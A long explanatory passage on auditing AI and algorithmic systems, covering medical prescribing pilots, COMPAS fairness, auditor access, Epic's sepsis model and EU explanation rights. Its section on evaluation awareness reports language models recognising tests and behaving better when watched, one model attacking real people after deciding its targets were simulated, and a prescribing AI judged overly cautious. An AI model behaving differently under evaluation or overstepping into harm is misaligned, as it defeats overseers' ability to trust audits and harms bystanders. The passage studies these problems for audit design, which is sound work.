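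The table applies the bound to each stage, assuming that the reviewers find no failures and would have recognised any that occurred. The last row also assumes that physicians review 200 of the 2,000 prescriptions in a month.

| Prescriptions reviewed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of having seen a failure that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 3% | 10% |
| First 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
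| Sample of 200 | 1.5% | 18% |

A clean first stage would make it unlikely that the AI gets more than 3 prescriptions in 100 wrong. It would be weaker evidence about whether the AI would harm patients if it acted alone, because the physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. The second stage tests the AI alone, and a clean record up to the 500th patient would rule out common failures. But a dangerous reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would more likely than not still be undiscovered.

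Sampling in the third stage can reveal that the system has become much worse, perhaps after an update, but it is poor at catching a rare new fault. If two of the month's 2,000 patients get a wrong prescription, a 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps when the mistake causes a rash, but a patient whose cream does nothing may not report it.

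The bound is also weaker for small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on monitoring medicines, notes that 3/n applies to subgroups as well. If 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin and the system makes no errors on them, its failure rate for such patients could still be as high as 6%, ten times the bound for the whole group. That matters for a system that judges photographs of faces, since inflamed skin looks different on different people.

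To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News. Even if physicians disagreed with 10% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

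An earlier Utah pilot illustrates the difference between agreeing with physicians and being right. In the pilot, generative AI from the company Doctronic handles requests to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, when physicians working for the company reviewed the AI's decisions. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

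Out of every 1,000 requests, then, the first physician agreed with about 655 renewals and 193 refusals, which is 85% agreement overall. The company can accurately report 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on what it counts. The procedure biases the highest figure upward, because the second physician saw only renewals that the first had questioned, and so could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer procedure would also send a second physician some of the renewals that the first had approved.

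In slides titled *Healthcare AI*, state officials told Utah's medical licensing board that clinicians agreed with this AI as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible, since physicians cannot be expected to agree with a machine more than with their colleagues. However, two physicians who read the same AI-written summary may both miss something it left out. The officials had also started an independent evaluation.

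In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, the physician Eric Bressman (2026) objects that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are good enough, and study performance after deployment. He wants AI to meet common national standards before it is deployed, as doctors must before they get a licence. Utah's staged approach partly addresses this, because physicians check the early prescriptions and the state can refuse to let a company proceed. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), also lets state-vetted auditors receive de-identified patient data. But somebody still had to choose the 95% agreement figure, and a different regulator might have chosen 99%.

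### COMPAS and the choice of a standard

People can agree on every number in an audit and still disagree about whether the system passed. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest. In 2016 ProPublica analysed past scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk.

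Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Of the people rated high risk, similar shares of black and white defendants went on to be arrested again. Both sides were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that they were bound to find something like this, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

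FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk. ProPublica compared this rate across groups. The base rate *p* is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. Northpointe compared this value across groups. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.

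The identity follows from counting people. A group of N people includes pN reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. With a PPV of 0.6, for instance, it flags 4 people wrongly for every 6 it flags correctly. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

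Suppose the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.3. The table uses group sizes that give both groups the same number of reoffenders.

| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Reoffend and rated high risk | 210 | 210 |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 140 | 140 |
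| Do not reoffend, in total | 300 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The tool wrongly gives a high-risk rating to 140 of the 300 people in group A who would not have reoffended, and to 140 of the 700 such people in group B. Someone who would not have reoffended is therefore more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in group B, even though the rating is equally reliable in both groups.

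A designer could equalise the false positive rates, but only by letting the PPV differ between the groups or by missing more reoffenders in group A. If the tool wrongly flagged only 60 people in group A, the false positive rate there would also be 20%. A high-risk rating would then be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so a judge would have to read the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group. Alternatively, the designer could keep the PPV at 0.6 in both groups, but the tool would then miss 70% of group A's reoffenders instead of 30%.

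In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Because these rates differ, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal error rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone who is later arrested again. Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for high risk too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance in error rates at the higher cut-off.

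Better predictions would narrow the gap in false positive rates. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the same base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 would give false positive rates of 10% and 4%. But more accurate AI cannot correct a misleading outcome measure, and some of the difference in arrest rates may come from policing rather than crime.

The standard an auditor should apply depends largely on what happens to people rated high risk. Suppose the rating adds 12 months to a sentence. By Chouldechova's calculation for a simple policy of this kind, people in group A who would not reoffend serve 3.2 months more on average than such people in group B. They have a serious complaint, even though the ratings are equally reliable for both groups. If the rating instead brings help with housing or drug treatment, a wrong flag harms a person much less, and the agency mainly needs to know that the rating means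 the same thing for everyone. A legislature or court ought to choose the standard before the audit, because a vendor could pick whichever one its product already meets.

### How much access an auditor needs

ProPublica worked from past COMPAS scores and could not query the system. Some auditors can only query a system, and others can also examine its weights. Casper and colleagues distinguish the following kinds of access.

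| Access | What the auditor can use | Something she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs she chooses, and the outputs | Submit paired applications |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible word | See how close a refusal came to being an acceptance |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, with the option of training the model further | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures |
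| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results and details of deployment | Check whether the training data left out a group |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the others. A gradient, listed in the white-box row, shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An auditor can use it to move step by step towards an input that makes the model fail. With black-box access, she has to rely more on guesswork, and 100,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs on one input in a million.

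White-box access also lets an auditor study the parts of a system separately. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison because the model has learned to refuse, or because a filter blocks its answer. Users see the same refusal either way, but if the company changes the filter, only the chatbot whose model has learned to refuse will stay safe. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability despite its refusals. This test matters most if the company plans to release the weights, because anyone could then do the same training.

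*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit of a trained model should have at least black-box access. This access lets an auditor try new cases instead of relying on old records, and it works for any kind of model. It also carries less risk than stronger access. The results show how the system actually behaves, which an explanation of its internals may get wrong.

The two papers are compatible, since a minimum can still be insufficient. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Google had a point about source code, because a neural network's code does not contain its weights, but that does not justify withholding the weights.

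The access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is testing. She can check whether a lending model passes men and women at the same rate by running black-box tests on realistic applications, and access to the weights would add little. If the claim is that a model will never help anyone make a weapon, ordinary tests are weak evidence, because one success in a million attempts would refute it and people will try hard to get one. In either case she needs some outside-the-box information. For the lending model, this includes at least the cut-off the lender uses and whether its staff follow the model.

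Companies fear that white-box access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe a less risky arrangement that they call de facto white-box access. The auditor can run any test on the model's internals, but only on machines that prevent her from copying the weights. The company could still see which tests she runs, so if she wants to keep her test cases secret, she has to negotiate for that too.

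### Auditing text and actions

Lending models and COMPAS produce a number or a yes-or-no answer, which an auditor can compare with an outcome. A chatbot that answers medical questions produces paragraphs, which are harder to assess because two good answers may share almost no sentences and one bad sentence can ruin an otherwise excellent reply.

The auditor therefore has to turn the text into something she can count. She might write 500 questions as if from people with heart attack symptoms and check whether each answer tells the person to call an ambulance. This gives a clear result on one important point but ignores the rest of the answer. For a broader judgment, she can have doctors grade the answers, but doctors are expensive and disagree. Language models cost less, but their grades sometimes reverse when the same answer is graded again.

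Graders' mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, and a grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it will flag 90 dangerous ones and 198 safe ones. An auditor who reported the raw count would put the failure rate at 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Having a doctor read the 288 flagged answers would correct most of the error and cost far less than having one read all 10,000.

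Paired tests are also harder when the system produces text. If a chatbot writes one job reference for a man and another for a woman with the same record, the two will differ even if the model has no gender bias. The auditor has to generate many references for each candidate and check whether the man's differ from the woman's more than the man's differ among themselves. She also has to decide which differences matter. Calling one candidate "brilliant" and the other "hard-working" might affect who gets hired, while a difference in length might not.

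An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a company's files, can do damage while achieving the correct result. For example, an agent asked to cancel a duplicate subscription might cancel the right one but read private emails to find the password. An auditor who checked only the subscription would record a success. To detect the damage, the auditor needs a log of every action and a list of forbidden ones, but may still miss harmful actions that nobody thought to list.

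Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, it will make at least one in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. Testing the steps one at a time would make such an agent look much safer than it is.

To test whole tasks without harming anyone, the auditor has to build a realistic copy of the agent's workplace, with invented customers and files, and reset it after every run. Suppose each run costs $50. By the 3/n rule, the auditor would need 3,000 runs without a failure to conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Those runs would cost $150,000, whereas 3,000 single questions at one cent each would cost $30. Companies can get more cases for less money by reviewing what their agents do in real use, as Utah does with prescriptions, but any failures they find will already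 have affected customers.

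## Why a system can pass an audit and still fail in use

An auditor tests one version of a system, on selected cases, over a few days or weeks. People then rely on the audit report for months, while the company revises the system and customers use it on cases unlike those tested. In some audits, the company or the system itself can also detect that a test is under way.

### What changes after the test

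In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from a computer model that warned its hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses were reporting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) gives one possible cause as dataset shift, in which a model gets worse because the mix of cases has changed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, built the model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. That data contained no COVID-19 cases. But the alerts might have been accurate and still too many for an overstretched staff, since more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

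The model can also change after an audit. Suppose a company revises its model every month and an auditor tests it every January. Eleven of the year's twelve versions go untested. If each revision has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one of the eleven does so is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. A fault that is equally likely to arrive in any of those months will last six months on average before the next audit can find it. Freezing the model between audits would not solve the problem, because it would leave known faults in place for up to a year. Some systems learn from each case they decide. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that any disclosure of such a system's rule is out of date as soon as it is made.

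Customers also find new uses for a system. A hospital short of intensive-care beds might use sepsis scores to decide who gets one, although the model predicts who will develop sepsis, not who would benefit most from a bed. General-purpose chatbots are harder to audit because nobody can list everything people will ask them to do. Developers usually design evaluations with particular failures in mind, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the results are less informative about the full range of use.

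Even an accurate warning is useless if the staff ignore it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) estimated that a later version of Epic's model would produce about 24 false alerts for every true one. If a nurse spends three minutes on each alert, she spends 75 minutes for every true one, and she may reasonably stop looking. An auditor who examined only the model's scores would not discover that nurses had stopped looking, or that a supervisor overrides the alerts on busy shifts.

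### What outsiders found when they tested Epic's model

Researchers at Michigan tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, while hundreds of American hospitals were using it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays and that the model's area under the curve, or AUC, was 63%. This means that, given a random stay with sepsis and a random stay without, the model would score the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic's own fact sheet put the AUC at 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

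The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and a warning could have helped those patients most.

Epic defined sepsis by the codes that hospitals use for billing. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes are imprecise and do not capture what matters to patients. The Michigan team also ignored scores that came after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects an infection and prescribes antibiotics, the score can rise in response, and counting that score would credit the model with a prediction the doctor had already made.

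According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases. The AUC would have stayed the same because it does not depend on the threshold.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. In this outside test, the AUCs were close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported for this version. The new version also beat the old one at all four health systems. The table shows the results with each system's alert threshold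 set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to trigger an alert | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. So a hospital cannot use another hospital's good result to set its own threshold or predict how many false alarms to expect. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in that time. Those patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model gave a usable warning in only about 42% of all cases.

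The result also depends on what the researchers count, because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted once and 0.62 when each score counted separately. A hospital choosing a product might see the first figure, although the second is closer to what its nurses experience.

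Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. They recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. By Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results came out.

### When the audited party knows the test

Epic's test did not resemble its customers' wards, which is an ordinary problem. A worse one arises when the audited party can recognise the test. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software designed to defeat emissions tests, a case that Kroll and colleagues also mention. The software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but their measurements did not apply to cars on the road.

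An AI company could likewise arrange for its system to behave better for auditors than for customers. Recent language models need no such arrangement, because they often recognise evaluations by themselves. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The rate has risen fast. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported 1% to 2% for a model from early 2025 and 20.6% for an experimental one, though these figures come from different tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations.

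Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 tests and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, she can put the failure rate below 0.1%. Now suppose the model internally classes 96% of her cases as likely tests and, in the worst case, always behaves well on those. Only the other 120 show how it behaves when it doesn't class a case as a likely test, and she may not know which 120 they are. The bound on its failure rate in such cases is then 3/120, or 2.5%.

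Real models don't fit this worst case neatly. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and one that does may not act differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was true and in the opposite direction when it was false. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model might, for instance, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning that it would have heeded in real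 use.

A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result may also be compatible with OpenAI's, since the added sentence revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence.

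Anthropic reports that investigators who examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. That figure comes closer to what an auditor needs, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. The complaint is fair, because an auditor can't correct for an effect without knowing its size and direction. If she knew that tests halved the rate of bad behaviour, for example, she could double her estimate.

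Models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. A clean result deserves less confidence than it used to if the model suspects a test.

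### Testing in ordinary use

Researchers exposed the difference between Volkswagen's emissions in laboratory tests and on the road by measuring cars on ordinary roads. An AI auditor can similarly send test cases through the same channel as customers' requests, at times the company does not know in advance. She needs legal permission, particularly if the cases are invented loan applications, and the cases must be realistic enough that neither the company nor the model can pick them out.

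To deal with monthly revisions, she can also rerun a fixed set of cases on every new version before customers get it. Once she has written the cases and the scoring rules, each rerun takes mostly computer time, and the reruns would cover the eleven versions that a yearly audit misses. If the developers learn what is in the set, though, they may tune the model to it, so she should keep some cases secret and replace any that leak.

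Neither method detects a change in the population, so someone has to watch the real cases. Correct answers may take months to arrive, but some warning signs appear at once, such as the sudden rise in alerts that Michigan's nurses noticed without any statistics.

OpenAI has tried to bring real use into the test. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how its researchers remove identifying details from recent conversations, keep the opening part of each, and let a new model continue from there. The requests come from real users, so they cover more than the failures a test designer thought of, and the model has less reason to suspect a test. But those users were talking to an older model, and they may ask a more capable one for different things. The method also needs a large store of conversations, which an outside auditor has only if the company shares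 it.

Some failures will get past all of these tests, and incident reporting is meant to ensure that people learn from them. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists investigating incidents as one of the three jobs of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. The institute had to do this job itself after the July attack, which happened during its own testing. It published a report on the attack and its response, then investigated the model's behaviour, while Anthropic carried out a separate analysis (AISI, 2026). Others who use or test the same model can learn from such a report without first having the same incident themselves.

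Failure reports are a poor measure of how often a system fails. Twelve reports could come from a thousand uses or ten million, and some failures go unreported.

### Proving which model made a decision

Even if the auditor's tests are good, a borrower who is refused a loan may wonder whether the bank used the audited model in her case. Kroll and colleagues describe how a bank could prove that it did without revealing the model.

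The bank starts by making a cryptographic commitment to its model. A program uses the model's file to produce a secret opening key and a fingerprint, which is a string of characters that stays short however large the model is. The bank publishes the fingerprint with a date and keeps the model and the key. Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, and the bank cannot practically find a different model or key that would match it later.

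For each applicant, the bank then makes two more commitments, so there are three in all:

- A, to the model *f*
- B, to the applicant's data *x*
- C, to the decision *y*

Finally, the bank publishes a zero-knowledge proof that f(x) = y. Anyone can check this proof and be confident that the model in A, given the data in B, produces the decision in C, without learning anything else about the three. If the applicant goes to court, a judge can order the bank to open the envelopes and can confirm that the contents match.

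The bank can no longer invent a rule after the applicant complains, apply a harsher model to her than to her neighbour, or replace a discriminatory model with a neutral one before the court sees it. If the auditor's report includes the fingerprint of the version tested, the applicant can compare it with the fingerprint of the version used to refuse her. If the bank revised the model monthly and had it audited yearly, the two would not match in eleven months out of twelve. The bank could also prove facts about the model, for instance that her score would have been the same if she had been a man.

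If a system chooses partly at random, as most chatbots do, a company could run it repeatedly and keep the answer it liked. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues suggest generating all the random choices from a single recorded number, called a seed, which has to come from a source that no interested party controls, such as a public draw. Anyone with the model, the data and the seed could then reproduce the answer, provided the arithmetic is also repeatable.

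The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has summarized research on a related problem, how a company can prove that it trained a model the way it claims. Such proofs can be small and quick to check, but producing them takes a great deal of computation on top of the training itself. The researchers had not gone beyond logistic regression, the simple statistical method behind many credit scorecards and the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A model with a billion weights requires far more arithmetic for each decision, and the proof has to cover all of it.

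A bank that could not produce a proof for every decision could still publish the commitments, which take little computation, and let an inspector check a random sample. The inspector would choose decisions after the bank had committed to them, have the bank open those commitments in private, and rerun the model. If the bank had used the wrong model for 1% of its decisions, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Unlike with a zero-knowledge proof, the public would have to trust the inspector.

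Neither method shows that the applicant's data was correct. If a clerk recorded her debts wrongly, the bank can still prove that it used the right model, even though the figures were wrong. A commitment would not have caught Volkswagen either, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road. Nor would it catch a language model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test, since the model itself doesn't change. Kroll and colleagues are clear that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. Epic could have proved that every sepsis alert in Michigan came from the model it had validated, but that model would still have missed two-thirds of the cases.

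## Laws that give people a right to know about automated decisions

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records still list a €20,000 debt that she repaid years ago. To correct this, she has to learn that a computer scored her and that the old debt lowered her score. Then someone with the power to change the decision has to look at her proof of repayment. Legislators have created a duty for each step, requiring the organisation to give notice that it uses an automated system, explain the outcome, and offer human review.

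The later duties are of little use without the earlier ones. An applicant who doesn't know a model was used won't ask for an explanation, and without one she may send the reviewer her payslips when the problem is the debt. Laws differ most in which decisions trigger the duties. Companies fight hardest over this too, because if a decision isn't covered, the company owes the applicant nothing under that law.

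### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains versions of all three duties. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person herself, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds. Under each article, the organisation must tell her that automated decision-making exists and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her.

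Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender can therefore automate loan refusals if they fall under one of the exceptions and it provides the required safeguards.

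None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 does, but recitals are introductory passages that guide interpretation and are not binding on their own. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, nevertheless predicted that the regulation would in effect create such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but had left it in the recital. They argued that the articles required only a general account of how a system works, which an organisation could write before it had decided about anyone. On this reading, the bank could tell every applicant that it considers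 income, debts and payment history without telling this applicant that her debts were the reason for its decision.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) replied that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for instance to contest the decision under Article 22. They also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate explaining a system from explaining its decisions. That argument holds for a credit scorecard, because an applicant can use it to work out her own score, but it is weaker for a learned model.

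### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, first had to decide who owes the explanation when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

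If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the lender, which had made the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU (2023) closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores in almost all cases.

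The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needed to qualify for one of its exceptions. The Court of Justice left it to the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided one, and the German court had already expressed serious doubts.

A company can no longer escape the rule by having an employee sign the refusals if she nearly always follows the score. But the court did not say what percentage is enough. A low score that leads to refusal 99 times in 100 surely plays a decisive part, but one that does so 60 times in 100 might not. How often staff follow a score is evidence of its role but not proof, because a careful officer will also agree with a good score most of the time.

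### A €10 phone contract

The dispute over explanations reached the court after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which suggested that her credit was very good.

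In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had to give CK meaningful information or at least explain properly why it could not. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the company had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing more. CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who concluded that she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

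In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the main point in favour of a right to explanation. The judges reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it, so Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. This is close to Selbst and Powles's argument, though the judges also relied on the recital that Wachter and her co-authors had thought too weak.

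The court did not adopt the expert's list. According to its press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

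That suggestion resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter proposed with other colleagues, and it suits learned models. The bank could rerun its model without the €20,000 debt and tell the applicant that it would have approved her. The court also ruled that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain the decision.

CK's case also shows how slow it can be to enforce such a right. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the EU Court of Justice, which answered questions of law and sent the case back to the court in Vienna.

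### Trade secrets in court

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both claimed that their methods were trade secrets. In the Austrian case, the court ruled that a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, which requires these interests to be weighed in each case.

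American judges took a different approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting itself. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison mentioned that COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, had rated him high risk. Loomis argued that using the rating violated his right to due process, because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how the tool weighted the factors, so he could not challenge the weighting.

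The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that he could check the answers on which COMPAS had based the score, many of them from public records, and that the sentencing judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. The court let judges keep using COMPAS if it did not determine the sentence and if the report they received included written warnings, including one about Northpointe's secrecy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

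Checking the answers would reveal that someone had entered four previous arrests instead of one, but not that the formula gave far too much weight to an arrest at 17. A judge or regulator would at least see the weights under Luxembourg's procedure, but the Wisconsin judges upheld the use of a score whose formula they had not seen either. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The warnings probably help little, since general warnings have had weak effects in experiments on reliance.

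In 2017, a federal judge in Houston dealt with secrecy differently. Teachers there had sued their school district for using secret performance scores as grounds for dismissal. He let their due process claim go ahead because they could not check the scores, but he did not think they were entitled to the vendor's formula. In his view, if the district could not reveal how the scores worked, it should stop using them in dismissal decisions. This remedy protects both the vendor's secret and the teachers, but an agency may have to give up a tool that works well.

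### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR's rules apply only when a computer effectively makes the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems for credit scoring and hiring, even when a person has the final say. If such a decision has legal effects or affects someone about as seriously, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

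The refused borrower would send her request to the bank, even if the bank had bought the system from someone else. The bank would have to explain its own decision, not just pass on a description of the software. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The borrower would therefore normally use the GDPR if the refusal was fully automated, and the AI Act if a loan officer refused her after looking at the score.

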